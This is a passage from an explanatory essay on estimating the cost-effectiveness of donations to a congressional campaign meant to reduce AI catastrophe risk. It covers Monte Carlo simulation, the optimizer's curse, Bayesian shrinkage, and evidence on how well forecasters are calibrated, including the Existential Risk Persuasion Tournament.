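Monte Carlo simulation is the practical way to deal with all of this. A computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. An estimator can then read any interval or average off the resulting distribution. In the version below, a shared random number represents whatever pushes all of the author's guesses in the same direction.

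```
r = 0.3        # correlation between any two guesses
repeat 100,000 times:
    shared = random draw from normal(0, 1)
    for each factor i:
        own = random draw from normal(0, 1)
        error = exp(spread[i] * (sqrt(r) * shared + sqrt(1 - r) * own))
        if factor i is a probability or a share:
            odds = error * guess[i] / (1 - guess[i])
            x[i] = odds / (1 + odds)
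        else:
            x[i] = error * guess[i]
    save the product of all x[i]
report the mean and the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles
```

The cost of a vote should be entered as votes per dollar, 1/300 instead of 300, so that every factor multiplies and a higher value always favors the donation. The result is then an effect per dollar, which is safe to average. The program can be tested by setting r to 0, giving all eight factors a spread of 0.668 and treating them all as ordinary numbers. It should return a 90% interval from about 1/22 of the median to 22 times the median, and a mean about 6 times the median.

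A simulation can also allow for harm, which the logarithm method can't do, because a negative number has no logarithm. If Bores might have moved Congress the wrong way, an estimator can make that factor negative in some of the draws.

People who don't want to write code can use a tool such as Guesstimate, where the user types a range like "1 to 9" into a cell. According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, the program can turn that range into three different kinds of distribution. A normal distribution with a 90% interval of 1 to 9 has a median of 5, while a lognormal one has a median of 3. When eight of these factors are multiplied, using normal distributions instead of lognormal ones makes the mean ten times higher and the median far higher too. The normal version also gives each factor a 2% chance of being below zero. Lognormal is nearly always the better choice for a factor that could be several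 times too high or too low.

The percentiles from 100,000 draws are reliable, but the mean may not be. Its standard error is about 2% with a spread of 1.89, but about 80% with a spread of 3.33, the level that a correlation of 0.3 produces without caps. At the larger spread, a few enormous draws determine the mean. An estimator who runs the same simulation twice and gets two very different means should stop quoting the mean and work out which of the largest draws could really happen.

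## Correcting for having picked the best-looking option

Suppose the baker makes rough sales forecasts for ten empty shops and rents the one with the highest forecast. Even if the forecasts are right on average, the chosen shop's forecast is probably too high. A shop can top the list because it is good or because its forecast is too high, and usually both contribute.

Neyman picked Bores in a similar way. In the October post, Neyman compared the campaign with other candidates and with relationship-building in Congress, and judged it the best political donation available "by a factor of 2-3 or so". A basis point therefore probably costs more than $4.25 million, even if Neyman guessed every factor without bias.

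### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Someone estimates each one with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the chooser overestimates the chosen option by 0.85.

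The same arithmetic applies to the logarithm of a chain. If three donations are equally good, and each estimate has the spread of 1.89 calculated above for eight independent guesses, the average error of the highest estimate is 0.85 × 1.89, or 1.6. Since e^1.6 is about 5, the donation that looks best will typically look about five times better than it is.

Comparing more options increases the expected overestimate of the one that looks best. With thirty equally good options, it is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

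| Equally good options compared | Average error of the top estimate, in standard deviations | How many times too good it looks, at a spread of 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 47 |

The problem is smaller for real options, which are not equally good, because a much better option will usually look best even without an error in its favor. Smith and Winkler simulated this with three options whose true values were equally spaced. The disappointment figures they published in 2006 were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, so the table below uses the figures from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), converted to a chain with a spread of 1.89.

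| Distance between neighboring options, in standard deviations | Each option is really better than the next by | Chance of picking the best one | How many times too good the winner looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no difference) | 33% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 times | 50% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.6 times | 73% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 44 times | 92% | 1.5 |

The second row is the one to compare with Neyman's claim. If three political donations really differ by about a factor of two each, an estimator whose chains have this much error will pick the best donation half the time and will judge the chosen donation to be more than four times better than it is. Using the uncorrected 2006 figures would have put the overstatement in the third row at 1.5 times instead of 2.8.

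The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the mistake is in the estimate of what the chosen option will deliver, and not necessarily in the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, so a donor who has already decided to give to one of three campaigns can ignore the curse. It matters to someone deciding how much to give, or whether to accept a drawback such as a public donation record.

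### When some estimates are noisier than others

The ranking itself can be wrong when some estimates are more uncertain than others. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 either way. When the commenter generated the labels at random, the highest was 60, so anyone who picked that box would get 45 coins instead of 50.

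The pseudonymous blogger titotal ran a larger version in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), with 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects all came from the same distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates for 15 "grounded" charities had errors with a standard deviation of 50, and the estimates for 15 "speculative" ones had errors four times as large. Over ten thousand runs, the charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and the grounded charity with the highest estimate would usually have been a better choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

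A donor who compares Neyman's chain with a charity that has been through randomized trials is in a similar position. But the simulation assumes that speculative options are no better on average and no more varied than grounded ones, which may be false of politics. A few political gifts might do vastly more good than any ordinary charity, while most do nothing. As titotal points out, the right discount depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options. If the errors and the real differences are both twice as large for political gifts, those gifts deserve the same discount as other options.

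### Shrinkage

The standard correction is shrinkage. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrated it with beer ratings in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers by user reviews, treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, below one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, which scored 4.70.

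Nobody can count reviews for a price per basis point, so the estimator needs two other numbers. One is the spread of the estimate, s. The other is a prior, meaning a range for the true price that the estimator would have given before seeing this estimate. Let m be the logarithm of the price at the center of the prior and t the prior's spread. If y is the logarithm of the estimate and x the logarithm of the true price, Bayes' rule makes the probability of x proportional to

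exp(−(x − m)² / 2t²) × exp(−(y − x)² / 2s²)

The left part gets smaller as x moves away from the prior, and the right part gets smaller as x moves away from the estimate. Their product is another bell curve, and it peaks where the two pulls balance:

(x − m) / t² = (y − x) / s²

Solving for x gives

x = m + w(y − m), where w = t² / (t² + s²)

The corrected figure lies a fraction w of the way from the prior to the estimate. When the estimate is very precise, s is close to zero and w is close to 1, so the correction changes the estimate very little. As the estimate gets noisier, w falls towards zero and the corrected figure approaches the prior.

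For Neyman's price, take a prior centered on $100 million per basis point, the yardstick that a commenter applied to the October post, with a 90% range of ten times either way. The spread of that prior is ln 10 / 1.645, or 1.40. The rest of the calculation treats $4.25 million as a median with a spread of 1.89:

- The weight is 1.40² / (1.40² + 1.89²) = 0.354.
- The distance from the prior to the estimate is ln(4.25 / 100) = −3.16.
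- The corrected price is $100 million × e^(−3.16 × 0.354), or about $33 million per basis point.

That is almost eight times the original price but still three times better than the yardstick. The new 90% range is $5 million to $210 million, with about a 1 in 30 chance that the true price is $4.25 million or less.

Shrinkage also gets rid of an odd result. Without a prior, widening all eight guesses to five times either way made the gift look almost eight times better. With this prior, the price implied by the average effect per dollar goes from $17 million to $24 million, so the extra uncertainty now makes the gift look worse. (The $17 million is lower than $33 million because the average effect is higher than the typical one.)

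### How much rests on the prior

This prior is an illustration, and its range of a factor of ten either way is invented. The next table changes the prior but keeps Neyman's estimate and its spread.

| Center of the prior, per basis point | 90% range of 3 times either way | 10 times either way | 100 times either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $9.1 million | $7.4 million | $5.6 million |
| $100 million | $70 million | $33 million | $11 million |
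| $1 billion | $550 million | $140 million | $23 million |

The answers run from $5.6 million to $550 million, a factor of almost 100, even though they all use the same assumptions about Bores, Congress and the price of a vote. Someone who thinks good opportunities to reduce the risk are common will hardly change the estimate, while someone who thinks they are rare and all about equally expensive will give it very little weight.

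The result also depends on the spread of the estimate. If Neyman's eight guesses have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their product has a spread of 3.33, and the middle cell of the table rises from $33 million to $62 million.

There is also a risk of correcting twice. Neyman may have chosen 2% for Bores's effect on Congress because 10% felt implausible, in which case the 2% already includes some shrinkage. The same problem arises in GiveWell's analysis of deworming (giving children drugs against parasitic worms). The evidence that deworming raises income later in life comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, and GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13 to allow for that. titotal thinks that also correcting for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, because lucky trial results are part of the curse.

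### "Two to three times" and "25 times"

Shrinkage also applies to claims that one donation beats another. If two estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, shrinkage multiplies the logarithm of their ratio by the weight on the estimates. With the weight of 0.354, a donation estimated to be 2 to 3 times as good as the next-best political donation becomes 1.3 to 1.5 times as good.

Chance alone could easily produce the original lead. If ten donations were equally good and each estimate had an independent error with a spread of 1.89, the top estimate would typically be 2.8 times the runner-up.

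That is too harsh on Neyman, though, because the errors aren't independent. The guesses about the government and Congress are the same for every candidate, so a mistake in them can't raise Bores's ranking. If two candidates differ only in the closeness of the race, the cost of a vote and their influence in Congress, the part of the error that affects the ranking has a spread of 1.16. The lead then shrinks only to between 1.5 and 1.9 times, and chance alone would typically produce a lead of 1.9 times.

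In December 2025, Neyman made a much bigger claim, that donations to Bores that month were about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund. The figure is that high partly because it includes benefits other than preventing catastrophe. Neyman put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, but the chance that the future then goes extremely well at only 20%, and thought Bores would improve both. For donors who care only about preventing a takeover, Neyman estimated that donations to Bores were about 10 times better.

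With the same prior and spread for both kinds of donation, an estimated advantage of 25 times shrinks to about 3 times, and one of 10 times shrinks to about 2.3. Neyman's late-2025 estimate for Bores works out to $5.25 million per basis point, so a charity ten times worse would cost about $50 million per basis point. After shrinkage, the estimates are $35 million for Bores and $80 million for the charity. Bores is still ahead, but changing one or two factors could reverse the order. The shared guesses help less here than when comparing two candidates, because a research grant doesn't depend on what Congress does with a new member.

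### The dispute over priors

Karnofsky began his case for adjusting estimates with examples in which choosing the option with the highest estimate seems plainly wrong. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you guess wildly that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you followed the estimates alone, you would let the child drown. Karnofsky argued that such a rule gives nobody a reason to investigate further. It also rewards charities for announcing impressive programs and keeping quiet about the details.

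He also objected to rough safety margins. Some donors cut an estimate to 10% or 20% of its value and regard that as conservative, but the right fraction depends on how noisy the estimate is, how narrow the prior is and how far apart the two are. In the worked example above, the right fraction happens to be 13%. With a prior centered on $1 billion, it would be 3%.

Karnofsky's most extreme case used ordinary bell curves instead of a logarithmic scale. Suppose the prior for an action's value has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that the action is worth X, with an error that is also about X. The corrected value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then corrected to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the larger claim ends up with the smaller corrected value. On the logarithmic scale, a larger claim with the same spread always gets a larger corrected value.

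Toby Ord, the philosopher whose argument gives a lower bound on the chance of a decisive vote, replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting the estimates but not with the shape of the prior. He argued that neither kind of bell curve fits claims of enormous stakes. Karnofsky thought the curves were a more reasonable approximation than Ord did. Their disagreement matters for AI catastrophe because the whole case for a small donation depends on how seriously to take a tiny chance of a huge effect.

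Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, derived the formula for Karnofsky's post. He saw it mainly as an argument against taking calculations literally, and thought getting a precise answer from it was much harder. Karnofsky agreed that a formal version is rarely reasonable. He preferred to say openly that he was relying on intuition and let others challenge it.

Chris Smith, who had been mainly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, went further in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), treating shrinkage as a "wrong-way reduction". The writer David Chapman uses that term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has. Shrinkage needs a prior, and a sound prior needs records of past estimates alongside the true results. Such records don't exist in most areas where donors worry about the optimizer's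 curse, so people guess at a prior. Smith objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

He gave the example that, if asked for the chance that someone will develop a working computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime, he might say 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromise on 1 in 1,000. Multiplying that guess into a Fermi estimate treats it as if it were as well known as the odds of a coin toss. He suggested looking for options that seem good under several different models, choosing projects whose results people can observe, and learning more about the subject.

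The most persistent critic in the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* replied that anyone can specify a prior, and that a prior that is hard to defend is also hard to attack. The critic also argued that every selection method has its own version of the optimizer's curse. If a donor picks the option that looks good under the most models, the winner's count of models will be too high, just as expected value is when donors choose by that. The critic added that without probabilities, nobody would have discovered the curse or could say how large it is. Chris Smith answered that he was describing a hard problem that may have no neat solution, and that donors often can't tell how firm the evidence for each option is.

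Leaving an estimate unchanged is the same as setting w to 1, which requires an infinitely wide prior. A donor who uses the $4.25 million unchanged is therefore acting as if, before reading Neyman's post, a price of $4 per basis point had been as plausible as one of $4 million, which almost nobody believes. So Chris Smith's objection is a good reason to distrust the $33 million, but it doesn't support using the $4.25 million. It supports leaving both figures out of the decision and relying on other evidence.

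Gelman's post offers a partial way around the missing prior. In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues tested two remedies on decision trees. The parametric bootstrap treats the estimates as the truth, adds fresh random errors, picks the best-looking option again, and records how much the new estimate overstates that option's assumed value. A hierarchical model is used to infer the prior from the whole set of estimates.

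With many estimates, the hierarchical approach is to infer the prior from their spread. Suppose someone had made chains for 50 political donations, each with an independent error of spread 1.89, and the estimates had an overall spread of 2.35. Variances add, so the real differences between the donations would have a spread of √(2.35² − 1.89²), or 1.40, which is the prior in the worked example. If the overall spread were only 1.89, errors would explain all the variation, and there would be no sign that any donation was better than another.

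Nobody has 50 such estimates. A commenter under Neyman's post described public calculations this thorough as "vanishingly rare". Even a large set would show only how the donations differ from one another. If all 50 estimates used the same exaggerated figure for how much the government's decisions matter, the whole set would be too optimistic, and its center would be a biased prior.

### Who writes estimates, and which ones appear

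The public estimates are themselves a selected sample. Suppose many people estimate the price of a basis point for different donations, the true price is $100 million for every donation, and each estimate has a spread of 1.89. Suppose also that people publish only estimates below $10 million, because a post recommending an unremarkable donation isn't worth writing. About one estimate in nine would be published, and the typical published price would be $4 million. The closeness to Neyman's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that a published price of $4 million is not in itself much evidence of a good opportunity.

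Shrinkage with a correct prior already corrects for this filter. If authors decide whether to publish based only on the number they got, a reader who sees the number learns nothing more from the fact that it was published. In the imaginary case, the prior would be $100 million with no spread, so w would be zero and the reader would ignore every published estimate.

Shrinkage does not correct for an author trying several chains for the same donation and publishing the most favorable. If the $4.25 million were the best of three independent attempts, it would be about five times too favorable before any shrinkage, and correcting for both would give roughly $46 million instead of $33 million. Authors can do this without meaning to, because they will look for a forgotten route to impact if the first draft is disappointing and are more likely to stop checking if it is exciting. There is no sign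 that Neyman did this, and the October post includes several factors that lower the estimate, but readers can't see any author's discarded drafts.

Who chooses to write an estimate also biases the results. Someone who thinks Congress will have little influence on AI has no reason to spend days calculating the value of one seat, so most people who write these estimates already expect a large answer. Even if they choose every factor sincerely, the published estimates can be one-sided. Readers will usually find no opposing estimate, and may take that as a sign that there is no good case against the action. Neyman also kept most of the competing political opportunities private because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't tell whether Bores was the best of three options or of thirty.

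GiveWell's experience suggests that closer checking mostly lowers cost-effectiveness estimates. Karnofsky wrote that the more GiveWell dug into an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* adds that GiveWell staff found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for foreign aid. Those estimates were for health programs, whose effects are backed by far more data than the effects of a seat in Congress.

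The most useful addition would be more estimates from people who don't share Neyman's views. Dickens also asked for more people to check one another's work. More estimates would help because unrelated errors partly cancel, as Karnofsky pointed out. If three independent chains, each with a spread of 1.89, averaged $4.25 million, the spread of the average would be 1.09 and the corrected price would fall from $33 million to $14 million. Dickens's replication borrowed too much from Neyman's chain to count as a second independent chain. A skeptic who built a chain from scratch would add more information, even if the answer was close to Neyman's.

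## How well calibrated the people who supply the guesses are

The worked example of shrinkage assumed a 90% range of a factor of three either way for each of Neyman's eight guesses. Nobody has published a record of Neyman's past guesses to test that assumption against. But researchers have spent decades checking other people's forecasts, and their results suggest which guesses in the chain should have narrow ranges and which should have wide ones. They know most about forecasts of events a few months away, much less about probabilities below 1%, and very little about forecasts of what a law will do.

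### Measuring calibration

Suppose the baker writes down each evening the chance of selling out the next day. After 30 days the record looks like this.

| Stated chance of selling out | Days | Days the shop sold out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Calibration is how closely the first column matches the last. This baker is overconfident. A well-calibrated baker would have sold out on one of the days marked 10% and on nine of the days marked 90%.

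The Brier score summarizes a record like this as the average of (f − x)² over all the forecasts, where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. A sell-out on a day marked 10% adds 0.81 to the total, and a day marked 10% without one adds 0.01. Each row of the table adds up to 2.5, so the whole record scores 7.5 / 30, or 0.25, which is what anyone gets by saying 50% every time.

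With 30%, 50% and 70% in place of 10%, 50% and 90%, the same baker would have scored 0.22. Someone who wrote 50% every night would also have perfect calibration, since the shop sold out on 15 of the 30 days, but their forecasts wouldn't distinguish busy days from quiet ones. A good score therefore requires both calibration and some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

In a project published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 27,000 probability judgments from experts on politics and economics. Events the experts called 90% likely happened about 68% of the time, and events they called 10% likely happened about 30% of the time. The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, it often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw their questions at random instead of picking tricky ones.

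### Events within a year or so

The best results come from forecasting tournaments. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran four and paid five university teams to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year it grouped its most accurate forecasters into teams. These superforecasters stayed accurate the following year. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

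Pooled forecasts from superforecasters scored 0.146, and pooled forecasts from regular participants scored 0.195, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports. That is an improvement of a quarter. (Neither number is comparable with the baker's 0.25 unless it uses the same formula, because one common version of the Brier score counts the event and its opposite separately and so comes out twice as high.)

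*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* also points out that this evidence is narrow. Superforecasters are roughly the top 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and experts write tournament questions so that the answers can't be disputed afterwards. "Will Congress be 2% better on AI?" would be a poor tournament question, unlike "Will Bores win the primary?", because people could still disagree about the answer in 2030 even if they had all the facts.

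So the tournament results are relevant to Neyman's estimate of a 20% chance that Bores wins and, less directly, to the 1.6% chance of a narrow loss. They also suggest an easy way to improve both numbers, by asking several good forecasters for them and pooling the answers.

### Events decades away

Hardly anyone has scored 25-year forecasts. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge right or wrong, and that even precise ones can be hard to check if nobody still collects the statistics needed.

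*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers two sets of forecasts whose outcomes were all known by 2022. In 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a similar list and also judged how likely 40 possible border changes and secessions were.

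People who had studied nuclear weapons professionally had an average Brier score of 0.034 on that subject, against 0.057 for other forecasters. When they said something was more likely than not, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Experts had no advantage on borders (0.097 against 0.092), where errors grew with distance in time two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes.

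Most of the forecasters who had given 10% or more for the first five years also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. This matters for any chain with a time limit, because small yearly risks add up. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634).

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose slow-moving topics on which forecasters had a fair chance, that their groups were tiny, and that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, still calls extending tournament methods to long horizons an open problem. The Tetlock study does show that expertise can help over 25 years in a field with many past cases to learn from. Specialists in nuclear proliferation could compare old weapons programs, but someone guessing what Bores would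 do as commerce secretary in 2035 has no comparable set of past cases.

### Probabilities below 1%

Tetlock's forecasters answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points and had to round any probability below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. That makes the study nearly useless for learning whether people can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, which is the skill needed to estimate a donation's effect.

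The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, hides this sort of mistake. Suppose an event has a true chance of 2%. On average, someone who calls it impossible scores 0.0004 worse than someone who says 2%, while someone who says 4.5% scores 0.0006 worse, so the person who thinks it can't happen ranks higher. For this reason *The problem with the Brier score* advises against using it to tune forecasts of rare events. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. The penalty is infinite if an event occurs after the forecaster gave it a probability of zero.

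A better score doesn't fix the shortage of data. If a forecaster gives each of a thousand events a 1 in 1,000 chance when the true chance is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens. That chance would still be 37% if the forecaster were right, so a thousand questions can't reliably reveal a tenfold error.

Research on the direction of these errors seems contradictory. *Making better decisions in groups* summarizes experiments in which people overestimated rare events they had learned about from others and underestimated those they knew from experience. For example, a patient who has read a drug's leaflet may worry too much about a side effect, while a doctor who has prescribed the drug for years may worry too little. By that pattern, people would overestimate the chance of AI catastrophe, since they know about it only second-hand. But *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive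 Probabilities* found that even after a lot of practice with separate events, people still overestimated the chance that all of them would happen, though memory aids helped substantially.

The newest evidence concerns AI models, which donors may well ask to supply the guesses in a chain. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, asked 24 models about simulated worlds, including a city run by the original SimCity engine. The researchers could replay each world 1,000 times, so they knew the true probabilities. For events with an average chance of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ran from 5% to 30%. None of the 24 did better than someone answering 5% to every question.

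In apparent contrast, *Irrational Exuberance* (2019) reports that even when a set of estimates is unbiased overall, the events given the lowest probabilities can happen far more often than estimated.

The same forecaster can overrate events that are rare and underrate events they estimate to be rare. Suppose half of all events have a 1% chance and half have a 4% chance, and each estimate is either half or double the truth. The 1% events get estimates of 0.5% or 2%, an average of 1.25%, so the forecaster overrates them. But every event that gets an estimate of 0.5% really has a 1% chance, so the forecaster underrates those. Lee and colleagues picked their rare events by their true chance, and any noisy forecaster would overshoot on a set chosen that way. A reader of a chain sees only the estimates. The best-looking donation is probably worse than it looks, and for the same reason, all else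 equal, a tiny probability in a chain is more likely to be too small than too large.

The wording of the question can matter more than all of this. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. When the researchers showed the same people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Professional forecasters are probably less suggestible, but an estimator about to write "0.1%" could usefully answer the same question as "1 in how many?"

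### Experts and superforecasters on AI extinction

That survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most careful attempt so far to collect forecasts of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks from June to October 2022.

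Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and another forecast, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes.

It is hard to pay people for accuracy when the question is whether humanity survives. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments don't suit such questions, because feedback is slow and few short-term events are good proxies for the long-term outcome. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030. On questions that couldn't be scored in time, it rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers.

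| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, a narrower event than the "existential catastrophe" in Neyman's post.

Months of argument, with money at stake, hardly moved either side. The institute then asked a smaller group of 22 superforecasters and experts who disagreed about AI to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the worried half still gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical half gave 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found, due by 2030, is expected to close only about a twentieth of that gap.

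If humanity reaches 2100, that will be almost no evidence for either group over the other. The superforecasters' median gave that outcome a 99.62% chance and the experts' median gave it 97%, a ratio of 1.03. A ranking of forecasters can also depend heavily on one event, as Tetlock's old data show. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an 11% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat by 2022, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No one used them, so the experts have the better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

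This disagreement directly affects Neyman's estimate. Neyman thinks wise government would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, and elsewhere puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 25%, so the cut is a fifth of the risk. A fifth of the experts' 3% is 0.6 points, and a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.38% is 0.076 points. With everything else in the chain unchanged, the cost per basis point rises from $4.25 million to about $35 million for the median expert and $280 million for the median superforecaster. This overstates the gap somewhat, since an AI takeover needn't kill everyone. Still, a donor has to decide how much to trust each group before the rest of the arithmetic is much use.

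### Do the near-term results favor either side?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| Result that AI systems reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
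| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment, between 2021 and 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks.

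The same results give little evidence that the experts are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. They overestimated progress on cheap green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underrate technology in general. Among individual participants, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk.

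Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The crowd's median did much better than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Superforecasters who gave low estimates because they expected slow progress in AI should raise them. A mathematics medal won by an AI tells less to those who expected people to keep AI under control. The tournament didn't require participants to separate these reasons, so the resolved questions don't show how far the median estimate should move.

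Newer forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), reviews 18 months of predictions, including some Todd made for LEAP, a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in November 2025 to track forecasts about AI over time. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies were the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem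 in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and some were informal remarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a counterexample, since the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, although they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd also says most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

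An estimator should worry that so many errors went the same way. Averaging more people's guesses cancels out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a shared expectation of slow progress. In a chain like Neyman's, faster progress may raise the risk, and so the value of wise government, but it also means that more of the important decisions may come before a new member of Congress has any seniority.

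### Forecasting what an intervention does

Most of Neyman's factors are guesses about effects, such as how money affects votes or how a member affects Congress. Skill at predicting events may not carry over to estimating these effects.

The clearest test is a 2021 study in *Nature* led by the behavioral scientist Katherine Milkman. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programs to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and the researchers tested them simultaneously on about 61,000 members. About 45% of the programs significantly raised weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The researchers also asked outsiders, including public health professors and people who design such programs for a living, to predict the effects. Their predictions had almost no correlation with the results and were about nine times too high on average.

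If Neyman's estimate of Bores's effect on Congress were nine times too high, the 2% would become about 0.2% and the price would rise to $38 million per basis point. That figure isn't a reliable estimate, because gym reminders have little in common with legislation. But the forecasters in the gym study had decades of published experiments to draw on, and anyone guessing the 2% has none.

Published experiments can mislead too. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of "nudges", such as reworded letters and simpler forms, in academic journals with all the trials run by two large units that do this work for American governments. The journal trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while the government trials, which covered 23 million people, raised it by 1.4 points. They estimate that about 70% of the difference comes from journals favoring small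 studies with impressive results, so the cause is again mostly selection, although people often cite the difference as a case of effects shrinking at scale. An estimator who borrows an effect size from a famous success should expect a much smaller effect.

Almost no one has collected forecasts of what AI policies would do. One exception is a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. They thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% without those capabilities and 1.5% with them, falling to 0.4% if governments required screening of synthetic DNA orders and AI companies protected their models against misuse. A Fermi estimate of a policy's effect needs numbers like these, but nobody can check them, and they are conditional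 forecasts, which creates a separate problem.

### "If the law passes" and "because the law passes"

A forecast conditional on a law is the probability of catastrophe in the futures where the law passes. The law's effect is how much passing it would change the risk in a given future. Comparing forecasts with and without the law doesn't measure that effect when something else influences both the risk and whether the law passes.

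As a made-up example, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes an alarming turn over the next few years and a 70% chance that things stay calm.

| | Alarming future | Calm future |
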